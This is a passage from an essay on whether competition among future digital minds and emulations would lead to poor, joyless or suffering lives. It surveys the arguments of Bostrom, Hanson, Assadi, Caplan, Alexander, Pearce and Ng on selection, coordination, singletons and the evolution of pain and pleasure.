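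This calculation shows only that growth must stop. For the population to catch up afterwards, people must also be free to reproduce, and Hanson says his prediction holds unless strong central controls prevent it. A commenter on *This is the Dream Time* thinks such controls are likely wherever reproduction causes trouble for whoever is in charge. So premise 4 depends heavily on premise 1. Premise 4 is also a prediction about income, not yet about misery, since Hanson expects these poor descendants to be basically happy.

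### What selection would remove

Humans lived near subsistence for most of their history and still danced, told jokes and fell in love. Poverty alone would therefore not remove what we value from a future. Premise 5 is the further claim that minds which devote any resources to such things will be outcompeted by minds that don't.

Bostrom's 2004 paper is largely about this premise and starts from a common reason for rejecting it. Evolution began with unconscious organisms and led to creatures that think and feel. Cultural and technological change has since given people longer lives and more knowledge. On what he calls the Panglossian view, this record is a good reason to expect evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable.

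One problem with the Panglossian view is that we would see a long record of progress even if progress were very unlikely. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before anyone there can wonder about their origins. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the other planets and sees a long history of success. Our existence is therefore no evidence that life usually does well. The details of that history might still be evidence, and Bostrom leaves them for others to examine. His main objection is that even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the traits that helped our ancestors survive may stop being useful.

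He illustrates this with two scenarios. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, emulations learn to separate their minds into parts and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulation can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, hire a better language module to express its thoughts, and eventually pay an executive module to read its goals and run its life. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise. Some emulations insist on doing everything themselves, but they are less efficient and dwindle, and what remains could be the unconscious world.

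This outcome depends on which way of organizing a mind is most efficient. An arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module so closely that the most efficient bundle is about as large as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that possibility but sees no strong reason to rely on it, because human minds may be optimal only for brains made of neurons.

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but everything that conscious beings enjoy for its own sake disappears, including humour, games, friendship and parenting. These activities, or the dispositions behind them, helped our ancestors to reproduce, but the fittest minds of the future might do only dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

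The second scenario supports the conclusion because its workers struggle, but the first does not because it contains no conscious beings who could struggle. If selection is harsh enough to remove consciousness, premise 5 undermines the conclusion it was meant to support, though few people would be reassured by a lack of struggle that came from a lack of consciousness.

#### Whether showing off could save play

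Animals and people have always done things that look useless. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a splendid tail, so peahens can trust it as a sign of fitness. Perhaps poetry, sport and even consciousness will survive because they signal qualities that others can't observe directly.

Bostrom is sceptical. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without mates. Honest signals may also come to require fewer resources. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than Rolex watches, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Some displays have no value beyond what they signal, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. The point about auditors seems the most damaging because it could apply to almost any display, although an audit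 only helps people who trust the auditor.

#### Two ways to lose

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and worthwhile pleasures "eudaemonic". When he says that fitter minds might outcompete them, he could mean that eudaemonic minds run out of resources and die, or that they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of the total. For example, ten billion eudaemonic minds could keep everything they own while their rivals grow to 10^20 and take nearly all the resources that nobody yet owned. Bostrom calls this outcome a disaster too, because of what eudaemonic minds could have done with those resources.

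### A future that nobody chose

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. Assadi's historical example of an evolutionary future is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When these growing populations fought hunter-gatherers for land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming.

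Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi points out that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band that saw the whole future and refused to farm would have lost its land to a band that farmed. But the example supports premise 1 better than it supports the conclusion. Farming also made cities and writing possible, so the eventual results of an unchosen change can be quite different from the early ones.

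A future is evolutionary if it differs greatly and persistently from anything the most powerful actors would have chosen. Competition doesn't always lead to such a future. A society can set up competition between shops or political parties on purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied also counts as a choice, if it is a bargain those actors might have struck.

Competition could still have such an effect in the future, even if it can look too weak today. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the restrictions would probably help their economies. He gives two reasons why the freedom to keep such inefficient practices could be temporary. First, rich societies can afford them, but may not stay rich. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any practice to stay advantageous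 long enough to displace all the others. If technology eventually stops changing, the most competitive practices will have time to spread everywhere, and may then last indefinitely.

Competition could also change what minds want. Just as whales lost the feet their ancestors had, digital minds might lose goals that don't help them work or reproduce. Even if competition later ended, the minds then free to choose the future would already have different values from ours.

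### Whether good values could compete

The argument so far has assumed that minds with good values do worse in competition. One way this could happen is that competition leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two civilisations each have 100 units of resources and each spends 40 on weapons out of fear of the other. If both agreed to spend only 10, neither would lose relative strength, and each would have 90 units left instead of 60. Both therefore have a reason to agree, even if one wants to build cathedrals and the other paperclips.

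Coordination is the obvious remedy for this kind of waste, but it requires the parties to trust each other. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid the war, but the stronger country might use its new resources to demand more. Future rivals might solve this by jointly building a robot to enforce their treaty, though they would then have to trust the robot. In 2015 a programming contest asked for code that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads honestly but secretly approved fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes the detector analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead.

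#### Copying a rival's strategy

Agents with good values might also lose because some rivals have a real advantage over them. This depends on how much of a rival's strategy they can copy. A civilisation that wants happy lives can mine, trade and fight exactly as a civilisation of paperclip makers would, and behave differently only when it uses the resources it has gained. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can always do roughly this, so their values put them at no inherent disadvantage. Assadi mentions a milder version of this plan, in which groups compete hard at first and pursue their own values once they are safe.

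The plan looks quite feasible for settling space. A probe that can cross between galaxies and build copies of itself must already carry enormous amounts of information, and instructions to create happy lives once settlement is over would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without them after a journey of ten billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only a limited region, and the race to settle it would end before that gap mattered. In unlimited space, the difference in speed would eventually decide the race.

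*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives a more pessimistic model. Colonists land at a star, grow, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. If colonists' preferences vary enough and the process goes on long enough, those at the front will be the ones who do whatever it takes to stay there. Anyone who pauses to build a lasting civilisation falls behind. Life at the front is also wasteful, since on average only one of the seeds launched from each star founds a new colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

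The two pictures differ in how many generations selection has to act. *Space races* notes that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so many generations give the fastest many chances to pull ahead. If probes fly much farther at a time, there are few generations, and settlement uses limited resources. But the long-range model behind this reply isn't optimised for speed, and internal competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) says the eventual mix of cautious and rapacious colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Selection would have little variation to act on if all the early probes carried the same reliable instructions.

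#### Where copying fails

Copying a rival doesn't help much if the rival is a power-maximiser, which seeks growth and resources for their own sake. Suppose burning a galaxy gets the next wave of ships to its destination 1% faster. Someone who wants happy lives and someone who wants paperclips would both rather keep the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn it. A power-maximiser doesn't regard the burning as a loss, so it has no reason to agree. A civilisation that copies it will keep up, but may have few resources left for anything good.

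Good values could handicap a civilisation in other ways. It might refuse to lie or to attack first, or it might have fragile biological humans to protect. The most effective way to compete might involve misery or tyranny, in which case a civilisation that used it would create what it hoped to prevent. A civilisation that stops to ask whether it is making a moral mistake also loses time to rivals that don't.

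Keeping its values stable could put a mind at a large disadvantage. Suppose a mind wants all its descendants to share its aims, and loses 5% of its growth in every generation to checking them. After 100 generations it has 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the descendants it would have had without the checks. A mind that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip the checks. Error-correcting codes might make exact copies very easy to check, but they would help less with descendants that learn or redesign themselves.

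One can easily invent values that would outcompete one's own, but that does not show that anyone will ever hold them. Perhaps no existing person or company is a pure power-maximiser. But agents who value growth slightly more for its own sake might compete slightly better, so selection could push minds in that direction even if none of them started there.

### What could stop the competition

Bostrom considers several responses to a bad evolutionary trend. One is to accept it, on the grounds that fitter minds have a better claim to the world's resources. He objects that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

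Another response is to prevent the fitter but emptier minds from ever arising. Emulations could verify every copy before running it, but new kinds of mind could still come from learning, enhancement or combinations of modules, and a society that prohibited all of these would stagnate. The plan also comes too late, because some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure for an advantage, and there is no ethical way to remove them from the population.

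The remaining option is to change which minds do well. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most productive. Emptier minds could then be useful to eudaemonic ones, much as other species are useful to humans. Robots that own property but feel nothing might increase the resources that eudaemonic minds have.

Bostrom doubts that a market alone would preserve eudaemonic lives, even though people who value them can pay for them. He gives three reasons. Stronger minds might steal from weaker ones, openly or by taking control of governments. Some eudaemonic minds might gradually change their values, or have descendants with different ones. And a million people might want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, while each leaves the cost to the others because one contribution makes so little difference.

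A single country's taxes and subsidies would not be enough to control evolution, because they would make the country less productive than its rivals. Selection would then continue among countries instead of among individuals. A country that expected to fall behind might abandon the policy beforehand. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at its highest level, could do so. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a machine. It could even be a moral code that was widespread enough and included provisions for its own enforcement.

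He also considers whether eudaemonic minds could survive without planning a singleton. They are less efficient than their rivals, but unlike plants and animals they can make alliances. If technology lets minds commit permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic minds might join the winning side of a war and be safe afterwards. But the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, reached with more bloodshed than a planned one.

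#### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks a world government is only one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. Another is strong multilateral coordination. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one spot over every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

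The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If defence became that strong again, a group could live inefficiently without being displaced by its neighbours. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until none can affect another.

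If none of the three conditions holds, Assadi finds it hard to see how we could avoid an evolutionary future. This gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is their product, 0.21. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist but fail to use its power. Assadi also allows for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20%, the bound falls to 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.17.

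He wants to show that dismissing an evolutionary future takes confidence, and the formula shows how much. If all three probabilities were 0.2, the bound would be below 1%, so someone who was 80% confident at every step could largely dismiss that future. But the last step concerns how likely a strong defensive advantage is in a world that has already failed to form a government or to coordinate, and 80% is a lot of confidence to have about the weapons of the far future.

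The bound also depends on the three conditions being the only ways to avoid a future of struggle. A believer in strategy-stealing might question this, because if every competitor behaves the same way until the race is over, competition may not select for particular values, even if nobody governs or coordinates. But the competitors still need a time when it is safe to stop competing and spend what they have, so this objection seems to rely on a defensive advantage.

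### The dangers of control

The powers that could stop harmful competition could also do great harm. Bostrom warns that a singleton might become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no outside world to fall behind, so it could stagnate safely. Its rulers would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threatened them.

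Power-maximisers would be especially hard to prevent. Since nobody can bargain with them, a government would have to stop anyone from creating them or stop them from growing. That could mean limits on reproduction, weapons, new technology and settling space. The government would also have to watch for similar values in its own agencies, where officials who value their agency's power for its own sake may well win promotion. These limits would have to last, because a world government that collapsed after a million years would have been in control for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

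It isn't clear that we can do much about this now. Assadi observes that people who worry about an evolutionary future tend to think decision-makers have little power to shape history, so they should also doubt that their own decisions will prevent that future. He suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government.

An opponent of a singleton could go further and argue that much of what we value came from the competition it would suppress. Foragers enforced rules against violence, boasting and forming factions, but covertly breaking these rules may have done more than obeying them to make humans clever. War later shaped farming societies, and capitalism shaped industrial ones. Our values keep changing, so a government that protected them might be protecting a passing fashion. On this view, our descendants can keep something unusual, such as open inquiry,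 only if it belongs to a way of life that can survive competition.

This is a good objection to freezing present values, but it is much less convincing as a defence of unlimited competition. War may have produced stronger states, but it doesn't follow that more war would improve them, and Bostrom's answer about the plague also applies here. The foragers' rules also did some good by suppressing the violence that had kept primate groups small.

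### How bleak a world of power-maximisers would be

Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He points out that it could be an existential catastrophe without being worse than nothing, if it fell drastically short of what was possible. He also doubts that the traits which spread most successfully will be exactly the ones that make a future good.

Power-maximisers that faced serious rivals would probably need to be very intelligent, since they would have to build ships, fight other minds and solve new problems quickly. This is a reason to doubt the bleakest prediction, that competition would leave only mindless machines that copy themselves. Their world would contain a great deal of consciousness if any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, but it might contain none if consciousness takes many resources and isn't needed for intelligence. Nobody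 knows which view is right, and the Mindless Outsourcers scenario depends heavily on the answer.

Some other goods might be useful enough to survive. Minds that understand the world better can compete better, so knowledge would probably keep growing. Cooperation is often useful too, but it is most useful with partners who can offer something in return, and it gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. Beauty seems less likely to survive. A gazelle is beautiful partly because selection made it fast, but most people don't find missiles and factories beautiful, though competition shapes them too.

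For all these goods, the link between value and power might not survive intense selection for power. A school that hires teachers for their exam results may at first get good teachers, but if it selects hard enough it will get people who are good at raising exam results. Usefulness would protect a good thing only until something else did the same job more efficiently. But some goods may have no such substitute. For example, perhaps no mind can solve unfamiliar problems without something like curiosity.

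Competition might also fail to settle on a single winning design. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and much of any mind's environment is the behaviour of other minds. Power-maximisers might therefore live in changing ecosystems with many different strategies. That would at least be more varied than a universe full of paperclips, but they would still have wars. Their world may be more like wild nature than a factory, and people already disagree about whether wild nature is good.

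## Whether a life of struggle is a life of suffering

If the argument from competition is right, most successors will be poor and hard at work, but they won't necessarily be miserable. The fullest dispute about this concerns the emulations in Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). They work half or more of their waking hours because competition has pushed wages down to little more than the cost of running a mind. Hanson thinks most of their lives would be good. The economist Bryan Caplan replies that employers would rule the emulations by fear, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies that employers would drug them until they wanted nothing but work.

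### Hanson's defence of poor lives

Much of the pain of human poverty is physical. A poor emulation would not go hungry or fall ill from living in a damp room. The *Introduction* to Hanson's book describes virtual offices without intense hunger, cold, heat, grime or pain. Hanson also argues that poverty would carry less shame because nearly everyone would be poor.

The workers would also love their work, and each copy would remember agreeing to the purpose it was made for. Most would remember much recent leisure, even if they were about to work hard and then end. Employers may replace a depressed or lovesick emulation with a version saved before the trouble began. That would keep the average mood high, though presumably by ending the unhappy copy.

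Emulations earning "near subsistence" wages could have very different lives, depending on how far above subsistence those wages are. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* asks whether they would be 1% or 50% above, and someone replying on the same page guesses about 10%. Suppose that subsistence covers only the hours spent working, and that an hour of leisure costs as much to run as an hour of work. An emulation that works eight hours can then afford four hours of leisure if it earns 50% above subsistence, 48 minutes at 10%, and about five minutes at 1%.

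Hanson also points out that almost every animal that ever lived, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, had a near-subsistence income. Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, replies that saying this to middle-class parents whose child is going to earn a subsistence wage would make them feel worse. He is right that the history offers no comfort, but it still has some force as an argument, because anyone who holds that a life at subsistence can't be worth living has to say the same of most of their ancestors' lives.

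On whether those ancestors' lives were worth living, Hanson's slogan is that "poor folks do smile". In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, on Overcoming Bias, he recommends a documentary about Haitians who find joy amid devastation and loss, and adds that even in poor nations, far more people call themselves very or quite happy than unhappy. But Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) warns against a romantic view of life on very little, which people living in poverty do not share. The two findings are compatible, because a woman may be dissatisfied with her house and income and still be glad to be alive.

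A more direct measure compares poverty with death. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries whether they would take a drug that lengthened their lives but was so expensive that their household would live in poverty from then on. Their benchmark estimate is that losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. On this estimate, a year in poverty has a quarter of the value of a year out of poverty.

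The figure of a quarter is above zero, but it doesn't support Hanson, because the method could not have produced a negative number. Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead, because governments can hardly make policy on the basis that a poor person's death is an improvement. That is a sensible rule for governments, but it assumes what Hanson needs to show. The survey does show that people expect poverty to take away most of what makes a year good. Some of that expected loss must come from hunger and illness, which emulations would escape.

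### Caplan on fear

Caplan's more serious objection is that if hunger, pain and sudden death are optional for emulations, their creators could motivate them by threatening to impose these, and carrying out threats makes them credible. Hanson had anticipated this. He observes that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain, and infers that it isn't very useful for skilled work. Caplan answers that employers avoid pain because hurt workers would quit. Where workers couldn't quit, as under Stalin and the Nazis, their masters used pain freely.

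In a second exchange on Econlib, Hanson points out that slaves in those systems were not known for their productivity. He says research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical labour. He thinks the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not tortured into working. Caplan thinks this research has the same flaw, because it studies people who are free to leave. He cites the Soviet nuclear programme as a counterexample, since its leading scientists quickly produced a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. He says the main aim of the labour camps was to crush enemies, not to produce anything.

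Caplan also explains why past slave-owners offered rewards as well as punishments. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who were trying their best. If he executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output, he would kill 90% of his workforce. But the owner of a million copies of one person would know almost exactly what each could do, so he could use threats with much less waste.

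The bomb is one case, and it doesn't show that fear made the physicists work better, since their American counterparts had built one first without any threat of execution. Still, Caplan seems right that Hanson's evidence comes from free workers. Whether emulations would suffer at work then depends heavily on whether they could leave, which is more a matter of law and computer security than of wages. Hanson expects little slavery because wages would be close to running costs, so an owner who took a worker's wages would make almost no profit. But an owner who could get 5% more output from workers by frightening them would still gain.

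Another of Caplan's criticisms weakens this one. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and employers would have no need to threaten such people.

### Alexander on contentment

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander doesn't predict misery, and he concedes that it's hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he objects that *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented society, also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. He thinks we value things other than comfort, and he wants to defend those values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary".

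He then describes how emulations might lose them. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. An emulation has no body, and its employer can restore a damaged mind from a backup, so employers would have little reason not to keep every worker on a strong dose. They would give more to any worker who began to wonder about philosophy. Employers might also gain control of the brain's reward centres, and Alexander regards a worker under such control as worse off than a slave. He finds it hard to say what consciousness would amount to in such a world, and suggests that the world might at best be a lesser version of a universe converted into pleasure. It would be close to the copied-bliss world, except that its inhabitants would have jobs.

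In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies partly by pointing to Alexander's own life. Alexander has a demanding job, writes long essays in his spare time, and is the kind of person an emulation economy would copy, yet he seems to find value only in his few hours of leisure. Hanson also doubts that drugged drones would outcompete other workers. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, that people who attend to colleagues and office politics often overtake those who attend only to the task, and that love helps maintain relationships. These parts of the mind exist because they were useful to our ancestors, so he expects employers to repurpose them before discarding them.

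This is a good reply about the early years of an emulation economy, and Hanson applies it only to those years. A commenter on his post describes what might happen next. If researchers found a change that let an emulation do the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry and the researchers could live off the licence fees. Many people would therefore look for such changes. Emulations would keep taking the breaks that help human brains only until somebody removed the need for them.

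### Whether the most productive mood would be a pleasant one

Both critics assume that whoever controls the workers controls how they feel. Bostrom (2014) makes this central to the problem in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of his book *Superintelligence*. He warns against imagining ourselves in the worker's place. You would hate to work constantly and never see your family again, but the worker might not. Owners could use the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery to set a worker's mood independently of its circumstances. If they care only about returns, they will choose the most productive mood.

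Human happiness gives some grounds for optimism. People worldwide rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and surveys of recent feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has helped humans function almost everywhere, perhaps it would help emulations too. Bostrom finds this inference weak, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not suit modified minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have spread because it signalled good health and good connections, in which case it could disappear once nobody needed the signal. Joyful people may also be more prone to flights of fancy, which most employers don't want, and the best workers might be sullen or anxious about mistakes.

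Bostrom illustrates the pessimistic case with a worker running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles, whose next break is more than 49 years away and will also be its death. In the optimistic case, the most productive state is joyful eagerness, and the emulation economy is close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which is nearer the truth. He therefore recommends keeping some power to intervene, and a way out for workers whose lives become worse than not existing.

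Selection therefore gives much weaker grounds for predicting how workers will feel than copying gives for predicting poverty. Selection favours a feeling only if it raises output. Suppose eager workers produce 100 units a day and anxious ones 99. Harsh competition would then fill the world with eager workers, but if the anxious ones produced 101, it would fill the world with anxious workers instead. Where margins are thin, a difference this small could determine how trillions of workers feel. A small tax might also prevent the bad result. In this example, a 2% tax on anxious labour would be enough, if someone could collect it everywhere.

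#### How people feel while working

Humans are the only workers researchers have been able to ask how they feel. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2004) had 909 employed women in Texas divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each from 0 to 6. During work, positive feelings averaged 3.62 and negative ones 0.97. Among the common activities, only commuting was rated lower for positive feelings. In Britain, Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) analysed more than a million answers to a smartphone app that asked people at random moments how they felt. Paid work ranked second to last among 40 activities, just above being ill in bed.

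Most people would rather be doing something else, but they aren't miserable at work, and the average working moment in the Texas study was well on the positive side. How people feel at work also depends on what the work demands. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre (1989) signalled 78 workers at random times for a week and found that most of their experiences of "flow", in which a person has the skill to match a hard task, came at work rather than in leisure. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) sampled 2,250 adults by phone and found that their minds were wandering 47% of the time and that they were less happy when it happened, which may ease Alexander's worry about minds that can't wander a little.

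None of this evidence comes from people who work twelve hours a day indefinitely. The women in Texas went home in the evening and could resign. Emulations of people who love their jobs might enjoy work more than these women did, or they might enjoy it less than expected because some of the pleasure had come from choosing to work.

People may also get used to hard conditions. A classic study by Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) compared 22 lottery winners, 22 similar people who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the people who hadn't won at 3.82, and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims were less happy than the others but still above the midpoint. However, the groups were small, and nobody had measured their happiness before the event. Richard Lucas (2007) used two national panels that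 had followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from years before they became disabled to years afterwards. Their well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. People do adapt to some changes, but we can't assume that everyone adapts to everything. An emulation that lasts an hour would have no time to adapt, and would feel however its original felt at the moment of copying.

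### What pain does, and whether something else could do it

If suffering were the only way to protect a mind from harm, competition would preserve suffering. Pain interrupts whatever an animal is doing, teaches it to avoid the cause, and makes it rest an injured limb. People born unable to feel pain show how useful it is. James Cox and colleagues (2006) studied three related families in northern Pakistan in which six people had never felt pain, and traced the condition to the gene SCN9A. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. The boy who first drew the researchers' attention had performed in the street by putting knives through his arms, and he died just before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

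But the information pain carries doesn't have to hurt. A thermostat registers that a room is too cold without feeling discomfort. Likewise, a learning machine doesn't need negative rewards. Suppose a machine in an endless task gets −10 for failure and 0 for success, and gives each reward 0.99 times the weight of the one before. Adding 100 to every reward, so that failure gives 90 and success 100, adds 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 to the value of every strategy and leaves their order unchanged. The machine learns the same behaviour either way, because only the gap between the rewards affects which strategy is best.

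The exception is a task that the machine can end. The machine then does best to stop early if every step gives a negative reward, and to carry on if every step gives a positive one. A worker whose life was Bostrom's treadmill would use an off switch if it had one. An employer that wants workers to stay therefore has some reason to keep their rewards positive, unless the employer controls the switch.

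A negative number in a program is not evidence of suffering, but the British philosopher David Pearce thinks that feelings could work in the same way. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he proposes using biotechnology to replace suffering in all sentient life with gradients of well-being. A person who touched a hot stove would go from delighted to merely content, and would want the delight back. Pearce would keep the highs and lows but move the whole scale upwards. Uniform bliss would leave nobody with a reason to do one thing instead of another.

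The surgeon Paul Brand's work with leprosy patients looks like a counterexample. Leprosy destroys the nerves that carry pain, so patients injure their hands and feet without noticing. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, Brand describes building a substitute warning system from pressure sensors that set off a light or a buzzer. Patients ignored the warnings when they wanted to carry on with what they were doing. He then had the sensors give an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. This worked until patients learned to switch the system off before doing anything risky. Brand concluded that the warning had to hurt and that the patient mustn't be able to disable it.

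This is strong evidence against relying on buzzers but weaker evidence against Pearce, because a buzzer leaves the patient feeling as good as before, while a drop from delight to contentment makes a person feel worse. The patients needed a signal they cared about. Brand's equipment could not test whether people would care enough about a drop that left them still feeling good.

#### Jo Cameron

The nearest thing to a test is the case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no anxiety. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she needed no painkillers after hand surgery at 66, and that she had had cuts and burns all her life without feeling pain. The paper linked her condition to a small stretch of DNA missing from a pseudogene, a sequence that resembles a working gene, and to high concentrations of anandamide,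 a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) later examined the molecular mechanism.

Cameron had reached 66 with almost no pain or anxiety, so a human can function without much of either. But their absence has led to injuries that she failed to notice, and access to surgeons may have protected her. A hunter-gatherer with the same genes might have died young.

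She is one person, and her condition doesn't quite match what Pearce proposes, because she seems to have lost some of the warning signal along with the suffering. His proposal requires a mind that notices a burn at once but is only slightly bothered by it. The loss might matter less for emulations, which have no skin to burn or joints to wear out and could use software to detect a failing processor. They would still need some substitute for the pain of having made a mistake or lost a friend.

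### Whether evolution favours suffering

A designer can choose Pearce's scale, but natural selection might favour a different one. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that natural selection should produce more suffering than enjoyment. Most animals die before they can reproduce, so failures far outnumber successes. If success brings enjoyment and failure brings suffering, total suffering seems bound to exceed total enjoyment. Ng supported this with a model in which feelings use up resources and evolution limits that use.

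A simplified version shows how it works. An animal fails with probability q and succeeds with probability 1 − q. Success gives it enjoyment E, and failure gives it suffering S. Its motivation depends on the gap between them, E + S, which has to reach some fixed level M. A feeling of strength x costs x^k, where k is greater than 1, so that strong feelings cost disproportionately more. Selection then minimises the expected cost:

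(1 − q) × E^k + q × S^k, given that E + S = M

When the animal's expected use of resources is at its minimum, shifting a little motivation from suffering to enjoyment doesn't reduce it, so E/S = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(k − 1)). When failure is common, evolution makes suffering mild, because the animal will feel it often, and enjoyment intense, because the animal will seldom feel it.

So when most animals fail, suffering is more frequent but enjoyment is more intense, and high mortality alone doesn't determine which total is greater. That depends on k. Suppose nine animals in ten fail. If k = 2, enjoyment is nine times as intense as suffering and one ninth as frequent, so the totals are equal. If k = 3, enjoyment is three times as intense, and total suffering is three times total enjoyment. If k = 1.5, enjoyment is 81 times as intense, and total enjoyment is nine times total suffering.

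In *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng found an error in Ng's own 1995 model, which others had been citing for years. They showed that correcting the error removes the model's result and leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. A higher rate of failure can even improve average welfare, depending on the species. They also suggest that the balance may lean further towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

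The model's assumptions are strong even for animals. A mouse has thousands of good and bad moments before it breeds or dies, and the model reduces them to a single outcome at the end. It also assumes that pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce, but Shulman and Bostrom's example of the fire is a reason to doubt that symmetry.

Very little of this carries over to designed minds. Firms would make copies to order, for jobs that already existed, so the failure rate would be lower than nine in ten. A designer could also decide to spend more resources on better feelings. In the example with k = 2, set M at 10. Evolution produces E = 9 and S = 1, at an expected cost of 9. Removing the suffering and raising enjoyment to 10 brings the expected cost to 10, which is 11% more. Pearce's version, where success gives 12 and failure still gives 2, has an expected cost of 18, twice that of the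 evolved version. If feelings use resources in this way, a mind without suffering would be viable in a mildly competitive world but might disappear in a very harsh one. Nobody knows, however, whether strong feelings would use any extra resources in a computer.

### Whether striving itself is suffering

Arthur Schopenhauer would have thought all this engineering pointless. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) he argues from the nature of wanting:

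- **P1:** All striving comes from a lack, from dissatisfaction with one's present state.
- **P2:** To feel such a lack is to suffer.
- **P3:** Satisfaction is brief, and either a new want or boredom follows it.
- **Conclusion:** A life of striving is mostly suffering.

If this is right, no choice of mood could save the toil world, because its workers would suffer simply by trying to do anything.

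P2 is the doubtful premise. A hungry man who can smell his dinner lacks it and wants it, but he may be enjoying himself. Someone halfway through a good crossword wants the answers but would be annoyed to be told them. Georg Simmel made a related reply in *Schopenhauer and Nietzsche* (1907), that we enjoy approaching a goal as well as reaching it. If suffering is defined as an unpleasant feeling that one wants to be rid of, then wanting something one lacks is not enough to count as suffering.

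Neuroscience also gives some support to distinguishing wanting from feeling. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats would not seek food and would have starved without help, yet when they tasted sugar they made the same facial expressions of pleasure as healthy rats. If striving and enjoyment depend on partly separate systems, a mind that strives a great deal could presumably feel any amount of enjoyment, including none. Some addicts, for example, seem to strive constantly for things they never enjoy.

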